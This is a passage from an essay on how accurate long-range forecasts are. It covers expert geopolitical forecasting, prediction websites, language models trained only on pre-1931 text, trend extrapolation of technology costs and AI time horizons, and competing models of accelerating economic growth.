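All the proliferation events occurred in three countries. The statistical test of the experts' advantage treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate cases, so its result looks more certain than it should. Someone in 1997 who was right about Pakistan and North Korea would have scored well at every horizon. Tetlock and colleagues checked whether the advantage depended on luck. They rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also acquired nuclear weapons, and then as if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had too, and the experts kept their advantage.

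The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. Experts put it at 5% over ten years and non-experts at 13%, so the experts scored better when it didn't happen. If it had happened by 2007, the experts' average score over the two shorter periods would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. A single event can therefore undo a good record that was built on events that didn't happen.

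The answer scale was also coarse. People could choose only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and the researchers told them to answer zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. A forecaster who thought an event had a 4% chance gave the same answer as one who thought it had a one-in-a-million chance. For a distant technology with large effects, whether anyone should prepare could depend on that difference. People also worked quickly, at about one country a minute, and left about 7% of the questions blank.

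None of the questions was about an invention. The closest were those on nuclear proliferation, because building a bomb is an engineering project. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that experts may have done better on these because the engineering requirements for a bomb are much better understood than the causes of secession. If so, specialists might have more of an advantage in forecasting fusion power, where the physics is well known, than in forecasting AGI. This is a guess, because the proliferation experts were predicting which states would copy a technology from 1945, and predicting whether anyone will invent a new one may be a different skill.

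The horizon is also still under thirty years. Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores and extended it. The projected error on borders reaches 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, just after 50 years, while the proliferation experts' projected error stays below that level even at 100. Neither projection is very reassuring, because the curve rests on only three horizons and 0.25 is easy to beat for events this rare, since the no-change rule scored below it at 25 years in both subjects.

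In the unresolved forecasts of nuclear war, experts and non-experts differed at ten years, but their average estimates were nearly the same at 50 years (29% and 30%) and at 100 years (40% and 42%). So even if the experts' better record does carry over to the distant future, it makes little difference here which group forecasters trust.

In the study, averaging several people's probabilities improved accuracy at every horizon, and it helped most at 25 years. A simple average was slightly more accurate at 25 years than a more sophisticated formula that had been more accurate at five and ten years. Tetlock and colleagues think this is because disagreements about the distant future come mostly from random error, which averaging removes, rather than from differences in what people know.

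People also tended to raise their probabilities too little as the period grew longer. If the yearly risk stays the same, an event with a 20% chance of happening within five years has about a 67% chance of happening within 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave a lower figure for the longer period than this calculation would. A lower figure is defensible if there is reason to expect the risk to fall, but otherwise it probably means the forecaster stuck too closely to the first number.

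### Why distant forecasts look better on prediction websites

PredictionBook and Metaculus are websites where volunteers record probabilities and later see how accurate they were. They have far more forecasts than Tetlock's study, but very few with long horizons. In one extract of 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts, only 1,369 had horizons of more than five years. A matching extract from Metaculus, which started in 2015, had 798 resolved yes-or-no questions, hardly any of which had horizons that long.

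On PredictionBook, accuracy seems to improve with distance. The average Brier score was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead, 0.149 for three to five years, and 0.140 for more than five. This is more likely because people ask different questions about distant dates than because they know more about them.

Suppose a site has two kinds of question, and lower scores are better. Forecasts of close elections score 0.20 a month ahead and 0.24 five years ahead. Forecasts of whether a stable monarchy will be abolished score 0.02 a month ahead and 0.05 five years ahead. Both kinds get worse with distance, but if elections make up 80% of the short-range questions and only half of the long-range ones, the average score improves from 0.164 to 0.145. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

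The PredictionBook figures fit this explanation. If every forecaster had been perfectly calibrated, the probabilities they gave would have earned an expected score of 0.138 for horizons under a year and 0.118 for horizons over five years. That drop of 0.020 is almost as large as the actual improvement of 0.022. So calibration hardly changed, and scores improved mainly because people gave more extreme probabilities to distant events, which makes sense if those questions were easier.

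The long-range questions that have resolved on young forecasting websites are also a biased sample. A question that asks whether something will happen by 2050 can resolve "yes" in 2026, but it usually can't resolve "no" until 2050. Until then, the sample will overrepresent events that happened early.

To see how distance affects accuracy, a researcher has to hold the question fixed, for example by comparing early and late forecasts of the same event. On that comparison, these sites provide some evidence that accuracy falls with distance. People on both sites also overestimated how often the events they were asked about would happen, and the bias grew with the horizon. This is a reason to be wary of one's first reaction to a plausible story about a distant event, although the record covers years rather than decades.

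### Talkie and the surprise of later events

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. If its training text stops in 1930, it has no data on later events, so researchers can test it on the 1960s without waiting. In April, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) released such a model, which they describe in *Introducing talkie*. Talkie has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931.

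In an early test, Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how surprising each was to the model. Average surprise rose after 1930, most steeply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

Surprise here is a calculation about text. The model gives a probability to each piece of the description in turn, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole description. Halving that probability adds one bit of surprise, so a description with a probability of 1 in 1,024 (2^10) has ten bits. Dividing by the length in bytes, which for English is roughly the number of characters, makes long and short descriptions comparable:

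bits per byte = −ln(*p*) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

Here *p* is the probability of the whole description. If a description is 80 bytes long and has a probability of 2^−120, its surprise is 120 / 80, or 1.5 bits per byte.

The probability of a sentence is different from the probability of the event it describes, so this is not a forecast. Any model of 1930s English would give "The Soviet Union launched Sputnik" a very low probability because the word "Sputnik" hardly occurs there, even if its training text was full of confident predictions of space travel. It would give "An earthquake struck Japan" a fairly high probability, although nobody in 1930 could have said when the next earthquake would come. The test grew out of work on how language changes. *A Model of the Language Process* (Duderstadt and Helm, 2026) starts from the fact that new words appear, old words shift in meaning and narratives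 change, all of which would make later text more surprising to a model.

A forecast also requires a comparison with what might have happened instead. For the British election of 1945, one could compare the probabilities Talkie assigns to "Labour won" and "the Conservatives won". The *New York Times* list contains only things that happened, so nobody can compute a Brier score from it. The flat part of the curve could mean that the model's predictive ability had run out by the 1960s, or equally that it never had any and the curve tracks changes in vocabulary.

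Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test on TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion parameters whose training text ends in 1913. They used 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines and found the same kind of rise in surprise. A modern model, trained on text about all of these events, stayed roughly flat, which rules out the explanation that descriptions of recent events are harder for any model to predict. But surprise in the old-text models began to rise shortly before their cutoff dates, for events that were not yet in the future, possibly because little of the training text comes from those last years. Most of TypewriterLM's training text comes from the nineteenth century.

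Talkie also makes predictions on request. According to The Decoder, it predicted that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days in 2026, although the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. The answer reads more like an average of a century of old books than the view of a well-informed person in 1930. Talkie also predicted that a second world war was unlikely, though its answer included a warning about "smouldering animosities" in Europe. A researcher could extract probabilities from answers like these and score them, but neither team has published such a test. Luo and colleagues list retrospective forecasting as future work.

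### How later knowledge gets into old text

The value of these models depends on keeping out everything written after the cutoff, which is difficult. A 1925 book may carry a preface from a 1960 edition, and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered their data for anachronisms, but an earlier version of Talkie could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The released version has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, which makes its prediction of peace even harder to interpret.

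Luo and colleagues traced two of their own leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series. The catalogue listed each series under the year it began, so volumes from decades later passed the filter. Modern AI can also cause leaks. Levine and colleagues found that newer systems for transcribing scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts. They also used current Claude models to teach Talkie to hold a conversation, and acknowledge that this affects its behaviour. After this training, a smaller version of Talkie answered in the style of an internet list.

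Leaks seem to be rare among well-known events. Luo and colleagues asked several models about events before and after their cutoffs. By the looser of two standards, the chat version of Talkie showed knowledge of 53% of the earlier events and 0.9% of the later ones. The best version of TypewriterLM scored 20% and 0.6% at recalling dates. But a model that can recall only a fifth of the events before its cutoff would probably also fail to reveal many leaks. Even a small leak could badly distort a forecasting test if the questions were about the leaked events.

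Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1930 would not work, though it would be much easier. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this kind of instruction on nine models with 477 forecasting questions. The models' written reasoning often appeared to follow the instruction, but their accuracy still reflected what they had learned about the outcomes. Removing every mention of the answer would not solve the problem either because, as *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains, anything written after the forecast date comes from the same later world as the outcome and can contain clues to it. A model could infer a 2023 recession from a 2024 article about unemployment, even if the article never used the word "recession".

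Here too, a good score has to be judged against the right baseline. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models a date and asked about economic growth. Some of the models were trained only on text from before the outcome, so they could not have memorized it. They still scored up to 0.64, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, because they had learned general patterns about dates and periods. Anyone who compared these models only with guessing would mistake that score for foresight or memory.

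A series of models with different training cutoffs could provide a better test. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists several such series. One of them, Ranke-4B, has versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. A researcher could ask the 1913 and 1946 versions the same question about 1960 and get forecasts made 47 and 14 years ahead. That would avoid comparing accuracy across different questions. However, the researcher would still know how history turned out, and might unintentionally choose questions that someone in 1913 would never have thought to ask.

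### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become good at forecasting the near future. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that they had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its test for comparing the two. The human standard comes from superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains that parity here means the scores are statistically indistinguishable. This doesn't show that they are equal, because a test with too few questions can miss a real gap. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people.

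ForecastBench began in 2024, so it cannot have scored any forecast that looked more than about two years ahead. De Neufville says that AI systems' main advantage is the amount of research they can do in half an hour. For one tournament question, his company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Forecasters have no comparable sources for the events of 2070. The systems' habit of working from historical base rates should be more useful at long range, if there is a suitable set of past cases.

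AI models may be especially weak at predicting dates, which scenarios for 2070 depend on heavily. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested leading models on scientific events that occurred after their training data ended. Giving the models relevant earlier research helped, but they still made large errors, the largest on questions about when something would happen.

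Superforecasters have no record over decades, which limits what an AI system's parity with them can show about distant scenarios. Most of the people who made the superforecasts for 2100, such as those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, won't live to see them resolved. If an AI system matches superforecasters on next year's elections, that is at most a reason to give its estimate for 2070 roughly as much weight as theirs.

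Old questions can't fairly test the systems that forecast best, because those systems have been trained on the answers. Models like Talkie avoid most of that problem but are much less capable. Talkie does worse on standard tests than a model of the same design trained on modern web pages, even when the questions leave out anything unknown in 1930. Levine and colleagues estimate that enough pre-1931 text survives to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. For now, only systems far weaker than the ones that match skilled people can be tested cleanly over several decades.

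## Extending technology trends and economic growth

A formula that extends a trend contains no information about later events, so researchers can test it on old data without the leaks of later information that affect such tests of language models. They cut off a price series at some past year, extend the trend and compare the result with what happened, and they can repeat this thousands of times if they have enough series. Forecasters also extend trends in world output, but the early data are much worse, and economists disagree about which curve to extend.

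### Cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from a general version of Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the general version, the cost of a technology changes by a steady percentage each year, so the logarithm of cost follows a straight line. The usual method is to fit a line and treat every departure from it as temporary. Farmer and Lafond assume instead that departures last:

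*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change, called the drift, and *n*(*t*) is a random shock with standard deviation *s*. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. If a shortage raises the price of solar panels by 15% this year, next year's price starts from the higher level, with no tendency to return to the old trend line.

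To forecast *T* years ahead, the forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes to estimate the drift, multiplies by *T* and adds the result to today's figure. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. There will be *T* new shocks, and because variances of independent shocks add up, they contribute *s*²*T*. The estimated drift is also slightly off, because it is an average of *m* noisy changes and so has a variance of *s*²/*m*. Multiplying the drift by *T* multiplies that variance by *T*². The total is

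error variance = *s*²(*T* + *T*²/*m*)

With 20 years of data and yearly noise of 0.15, about what solar panels have shown, the variance at ten years is 0.0225 × (10 + 5), or 0.34. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.58. Because these figures are in logarithms, one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.58, or about 1.8. At forty years the variance is 0.0225 × (40 + 80), or 2.7, and one standard deviation is a factor of about 5. A forecast of $1 a watt in forty years would then mean a two-in-three chance that the price is between about 20 cents and $5.

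At a forty-year horizon, two-thirds of the variance comes from not knowing the drift. A longer record of 80 years would cut the factor from 5 to about 3, assuming the drift was the same throughout.

### How the formula did on past costs

Farmer and Lafond collected cost series for 66 products, mostly chemicals but also transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that showed clear improvement. They made 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years, each using only six years of data. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The formula treats each year's shock as independent, but in most of the series, a year of faster-than-usual improvement tended to follow another.

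Adding a correlation between neighbouring years fixed this at nearly every horizon. But Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation to match the errors, and a direct estimate from the series was much lower. The good fit is therefore weaker evidence for the corrected formula than it seems. In the example above, the correction raises the factors to about 2.2 at ten years and 9 at forty.

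A trend can still be informative forty years ahead. If a cost has been falling by 10% a year, the central forecast is a 68-fold fall over that period, with a corrected one-standard-deviation range of about sevenfold to 600-fold. Forecasters therefore have good reason to expect a large fall but little basis for predicting its size.

The bigger problem is that Farmer and Lafond identified the 53 improving technologies from the complete series, which nobody would have had at the time. The 13 they dropped include nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly flat after inflation. So the formula describes how far an improving technology strays from its trend, but doesn't help forecasters judge whether a new technology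 will improve. Progress was also somewhat slower than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years, though few series were long enough to test there, and nobody has tested the formula at thirty years.

Fusion power has no cost series because nobody has sold any. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a way to estimate how fast a technology's cost will fall without one. Researchers ask experts how complex a design is and how much it must be customized for each site, then look up how fast costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. A fusion plant would probably rate as complex and custom-built, which would imply that its cost would fall slowly.

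### Trend lines against experts

Trend formulas have done better than experts in the one systematic comparison so far. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, a 2021 study led by Jing Meng of University College London, compared old forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The formulas' central estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate institute CMCC. The forecasts looked ahead ten years at most, and energy technologies tend to boom together, so the six results are not fully independent. However, the experts' narrow ranges are consistent with *A strategy to improve expert technology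 forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021), which notes that reviews of old forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident.

Both methods were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies. Energy modellers did far worse on solar power. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost fell by 15% a year. After a decade, the average projection would have been about four times the actual cost. Governments planned around these figures, although they were projections rather than forecasts. One cause of the error was that modellers had added "floor costs", levels below which they assumed prices would never fall, and prices repeatedly fell below them.

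Projections for 2050 have become outdated just as quickly. In 2015 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory projected that building a large solar plant in 2050 would cost $1,500 per kilowatt, as pv magazine reports, but by 2023 the actual cost was roughly $500. Wind experts surveyed in 2020 expected 2050 costs to be half what experts had predicted five years earlier, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. If new evidence can halve a thirty-year forecast within five years, its original range should have been much wider.

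Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. In both cases the experts expected costs to depart from the trend, and simply extending the trend would probably have been more accurate.

### Which years to fit

Anyone extending a trend must decide where it starts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

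A horizon that doubles every 207 days, or roughly seven months, grows about 39-fold in three years (5.3 doublings), while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 5,000-fold (12.3 doublings). Starting from one hour, the slower rate leads to a horizon of about a working week, and the faster rate to about two and a half working years.

Requiring a higher success rate hardly changes the measured speed of AI progress. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that in METR's original data, the length of tasks that models complete half the time doubled every 212 days. For tasks they complete 80% of the time, which are much shorter, the doubling time was 213 days. So the disagreement about AI's speed is mostly about which years to include.

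A short window picks up a real acceleration sooner, but it has fewer data points, so a lucky run can look like a new trend. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, errors kept shrinking as the window grew to 16 years, which generally favours long windows. The case for a short one depends on evidence that the trend has changed. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026), on the cost of launching cargo into space, found such a change around 2010 and based its central scenario on growth since then. In that scenario, the cost per kilogram falls from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. The study also tried windows of ten and thirty years as bullish and cautious alternatives, a sensible way to show how much the choice of window matters.

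*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does much the same for AI, fitting METR's data from 2019 and again from 2023, and describes the resulting dates as extrapolation rather than a forecast. Its uncertainty bands reflect which models go into the fit but leave out any error from METR's choice of tasks, which could matter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so part of any apparent change in the speed of progress since 2023 may come from the tasks. The fits also lack data on the longest horizons, because both METR and *The Customer Is the Builder* exclude those above 16 hours.

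Over thirty years, the choice of window hardly matters, because both trend lines give absurd results. Even with a doubling time of 207 days, a time horizon of one hour would grow to one of almost a trillion years of human work. The trend may give a rough date for AI that can do a month's work, but long before 2056 the growth will slow or the measure will become meaningless.

### Saturation

Growth that slows as it approaches a ceiling often follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Its growth rate is *r*(1 − *y*/*L*), where *y* is the current level, *L* is the ceiling and *r* is the initial rate. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% of its initial rate, and at 5% it is 95%. If *r* is 30% a year, going from 1% to 5% of the ceiling takes between five and six years and slows growth by only 1.2 percentage points. Yearly noise of 15 percentage points would hide that slowdown.

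This is why a forecaster can't infer from a good fit when a trend will end. If one forecaster puts the ceiling at 20 times today's level and another at 1,000 times, their curves fit the past about equally well, since both are still almost exponential. After thirty years at an *r* of 30%, their forecasts differ by a factor of about 45.

Fitting a curve to more history does not necessarily improve a forecast. In *Anticipating the Next Technology*, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2021) scored 120 infantry weapons from the years 1200 to 2018, from longbows to assault rifles, and fitted five growth curves to the scores. The five curves differed relatively little in fit, and the one they preferred implies that the typical weapon's score will nearly triple between 2018 and 2050. But they weighted range, muzzle velocity, rate of fire and projectile mass so that the score would rise smoothly. Projectile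 energy, a more natural measure, followed no regular trend over those centuries. Because the score was designed to rise smoothly, a curve's close fit to it is weak evidence that the smooth rise will continue.

Whether a trend has ended can also depend on the measure. The clock speed of computer processors rose several thousandfold between the early 1970s and the early 2000s, then levelled off at a few gigahertz because faster chips ran too hot. The number of transistors on a chip kept rising. A forecast made in 2000 that chips would keep improving would have held for transistor counts but not for clock speed. Many trends stop far short of the limits set by physical law.

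Under Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under its main rival, Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) explains that the two perform similarly because total production of most products has grown exponentially, so a fixed fall per doubling is also a fixed fall per year. It also shows that when production grows steadily, the two laws have the same formula for forecast error. As markets fill up and production growth slows, costs fall more slowly under Wright's law than under Moore's.

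The laws give different forecasts when sales stop growing. Suppose cost falls 20% with each doubling of total production, and total production doubles every two years. After twenty years, total production has doubled ten times and the cost has fallen 89%. If yearly sales instead stay flat from the start, the next three doublings take over three, almost seven and almost fourteen years. Total production then doubles fewer than three times in the twenty years, and the cost falls only 46%. A forecaster who uses Wright's law for 2070 therefore has to forecast sales as well, but Lafond and colleagues' tests, like most, took later production as known. The forecaster also has to choose a version of the law. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), which studied machines that make hydrogen from water, found that different defensible versions led to materially different projections at the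 same learning rate.

None of this justifies assuming that a trend will soon level off. The floor costs assumed for solar power were guesses about where its costs would stop falling, and they did more harm than assuming no limit would have.

### Steady growth in world output

The simplest forecast for the economy as a whole is that it will keep growing at its recent rate. World output has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades. At that rate it doubles every 23 years and is 4.4 times larger after fifty. American income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year since the 1870s, through two world wars and several industrial upheavals, and that steadiness is the best argument for extending the trend. Prices of long-dated bonds provide separate evidence of what investors expect.

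Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested how far ahead such forecasts stay calibrated. They used about 150 years of data on ten variables, such as growth, inflation and interest rates, from up to 18 countries, which gave 136 series. Six statistical models each forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, with a range that should contain the outcome 68% of the time. For variables that tend to return to an average, including growth in income per person, three of the models did as follows in the median series:

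| How often the range contained the outcome | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent years | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Gradual return to average | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Flexible persistence | 73% | 67% | 58% |

The "independent years" model treats each year as a new random draw around a constant average. Applied to growth, it is the same as Farmer and Lafond's random walk without the correction for correlated years, and its ranges were also too narrow. At ten years, it did better on the series where consecutive years are only weakly related, including income growth. In the "gradual return" model, known as AR(1), the effect of an unusual year shrinks by a fixed fraction each year. The "flexible persistence" model, which the economists Müller and Watson developed, uses slow waves in the data, and the user does not have to decide in advance how long shocks last.

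For interest rates and other variables that wander without returning to an average, a plain random walk was reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years. Lunsford and West found no model well calibrated at 50 years for either kind of variable. With the gradual-return model, coverage for the middle half of the series ranged from 28% to 80%. This is weak evidence that fifty-year forecasts fail, because each country offers only two fifty-year periods that do not overlap, and the same depression and world war affected most of these periods. Still, forecasters who give a narrow range for growth up to 2076 have no track record to support it.

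Growth at a constant rate also cannot continue for very long. In his 2021 essay *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculated that 2% annual growth for another 8,200 years, less time than people have been farming, would make the economy about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Economic value can grow without using more matter, since a better film needs no more atoms than a worse one, but it is hard to see how this could allow a single atom to support a whole world economy.

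Many people treat 2% or 3% annual growth as the neutral forecast, but a forecast that it will outlast this century needs an argument, just as a forecast of change does. Modern growth is already far faster than almost anything before 1800, and it must end at some point. We can't directly infer from this what will happen by 2070, since growth could fade over thousands of years.

### A sequence of growth modes

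In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson described human history as a few long periods of steady growth separated by abrupt accelerations. He estimated that the hunter-gatherer economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 and the industrial economy every 15. Each period ended after the economy had grown by a factor of a few hundred.

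If another transition speeds up growth as much as the earlier two did (about 280-fold and 60-fold), the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought such a growth mode might appear within the next century. He rightly called this a weak suggestion, since two past transitions are too few to predict the date or size of a third. But the pattern shows that growth can stay steady for thousands of years and then change within a few generations. A trend line could have closely fit perfect data on farming economies from 3000 BC to 1700 and still failed to predict the industrial revolution.

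### Growth that speeds up with size

Other economists see a single accelerating process. Michael Kremer, in a 1993 paper on population since one million BC, argued that more people have more ideas, and that any number of people can use the same idea. When better technology mainly leads to more people, this creates a feedback loop. Kremer found that for most of history, the population growth rate was roughly proportional to population.

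A simple version makes the growth rate *g* rise with output *Y*:

*g* = *a* × *Y*^*B*

When *B* is zero, growth is constant. When *B* is 0.5, an economy that becomes four times larger grows twice as fast. Output itself grows at the rate *g*, so the growth rate increases by a fraction *B* × *g* each year, which means that it changes at the rate *B* × *g*². It is easier to follow 1/*g*, because that falls by exactly *B* every year. It therefore reaches zero, and growth becomes infinite, after

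1/(*B* × *g*) years

If growth starts at 3% and *B* is 0.5, 1/*g* starts at 33.3 and falls by 0.5 a year, reaching zero after 67 years. Growth rises slowly at first. After 33 years it is 6% and output has quadrupled, compared with a 2.7-fold rise at a constant 3%. After 60 years growth is 30% and output is 100 times its starting level. The date is sensitive to both inputs. Reaching zero takes 133 years if *B* is 0.25, and 100 years if growth starts at 2% and *B* is 0.5.

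In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a version of this curve with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In his median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. With *B* at 0.5, the formula above would require growth of about 7% in 2020 for a date that close. That is more than twice the actual trend, so the world economy was already well behind the curve when Roodman fitted it.

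Output cannot be infinite, so the model must fail by that date. With *B* at 0.5, each doubling takes a little under a third of the time remaining. A year before the date, the economy would double in three and a half months, and a day before it, in seven hours. No one can build a power station in seven hours, so something the equation leaves out, such as construction time or raw materials, must slow growth before then, though the equation doesn't show when. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the growth process is unstable, not as a forecast.

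In a famous 1960 paper, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and its growth rate has been falling since the late 1960s. As people became richer they had fewer children, so rising output no longer led to the faster population growth that Kremer's loop depends on.

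### Ancient data and harder ideas

Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), objects that the accelerating curve relies on ancient figures that are little better than guesses. Estimates compiled by the US Census Bureau put world population at 1 million to 10 million in 10,000 BC and 170 million to 400 million in the year 1, so average growth over those ten thousand years could have been anywhere from 0.03% to 0.06% a year. Without trustworthy early figures, Garfinkel argues, the record fits two abrupt changes, farming and industry, about as well as it fits steady acceleration. If growth accelerates with the size of the economy, we should expect another acceleration because the economy is now large, but if growth jumps with particular inventions, another acceleration depends on whether a similar invention is coming.

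Some of Kremer's evidence doesn't depend on estimates of ancient population. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. When Europeans reached them thousands of years later, the largest region had the most advanced technology and the smallest had the least, as the theory predicts. There are only four regions, though, and they also differed in crops, animals and climate. The comparison supports the idea that more people produce more technology, but it doesn't show that growth accelerates smoothly enough to extend the curve.

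Charles Jones raises a different problem. He and three colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In Jones's kind of model, technology *A* grows at a rate

*g* = *c* × *R* × *A*^(−β)

where *R* is research effort, *c* is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. To keep *g* constant, research effort must grow at β times *g*. Their estimate of β for the American economy is about 3, so technology growth of 1.3% a year needs nearly 4% more research effort every year. Countries managed something like this for decades by educating more people and sending more of them into research, but that cannot continue once populations stop growing.

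If research effort stopped growing, 1/*g* would rise by 3 a year instead of falling by *B*. Growth of 1.3% would drop to about 0.4% after fifty years. The past century of steady growth may therefore have depended on an ever larger research effort, which is a reason to doubt forecasts of continued steady growth as well as forecasts of explosive growth.

Tom Davidson replies in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that AI could restore the broken loop. If machines can do research, a richer economy can build more researchers, whatever happens to birth rates. Suppose a 1% improvement in technology leads to *k*% more research effort. In a simplified version of Jones's model, *k* − β then takes the place of *B*. If β is 3 and *k* is 4, growth accelerates towards infinity, and if *k* is 2, it slows. Davidson thought there was more than a 10% chance of growth above 30% a year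 at some point this century.

This is a good answer to Jones, but it makes the forecast depend on machines replacing researchers. Forecasters then can't get the date by extending the historical curve, because it depends on when such machines arrive and how large *k* would be, and ancient population figures don't help estimate either.

### Models of automated research

Some recent models are designed to estimate these quantities directly. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI released GATE, a model that links investment in computing to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to growth. It includes Jones's declining returns to research and lets investment respond to the profits from automation. Its outputs depend on assumptions that users can vary, so they are projections in the sense used here.

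*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI systems that do AI research. A central quantity in the model is how well AI labour can substitute for human researchers across research tasks. Suppose a project has ten steps of equal length that must all happen, and AI makes nine of them instant. The project then takes a tenth of the time, and speeding up those nine steps further saves no more time. If researchers can switch to methods that avoid the tenth step, that limit disappears. Growth models can give either an explosion or a modest speed-up depending on the degree of substitution, which nobody has measured for AI systems able to do most research.

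Computing power is another possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that software accounts for about 52% of recent growth in AI capability and computing power for the rest. Automated researchers could speed up software progress fairly directly, but more computing power requires chips, factories and electricity, which take years to add.

The model also takes METR's time horizons as an input, and assumes that the growth of AI's research ability is proportional to the growth of the horizon. Its baseline uses the 96 tasks for which METR timed people and leaves out those whose length METR's researchers estimated. Replacing a doubling time of 207 days with one of 89 would make that input grow 2.3 times as fast. A model of this kind can show how automation might feed back into growth, but the dates it gives still depend on which few years of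 data the modeller extends.

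## Arguments from physical law

A machine that has never been on sale has no price trend to extend, but forecasters can still ask whether known physics allows it. A good answer can nearly settle the first of the four claims in a scenario, that the technology is possible. It is much weaker evidence that anyone will build it, and almost no evidence of when.

### Exploratory engineering

Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his work on molecular machines, calls this kind of reasoning exploratory engineering. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he compares it to the first, conceptual phase of ordinary design, but with a different purpose. Ordinary design leads to a product, whereas exploratory design, according to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, leads to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce.

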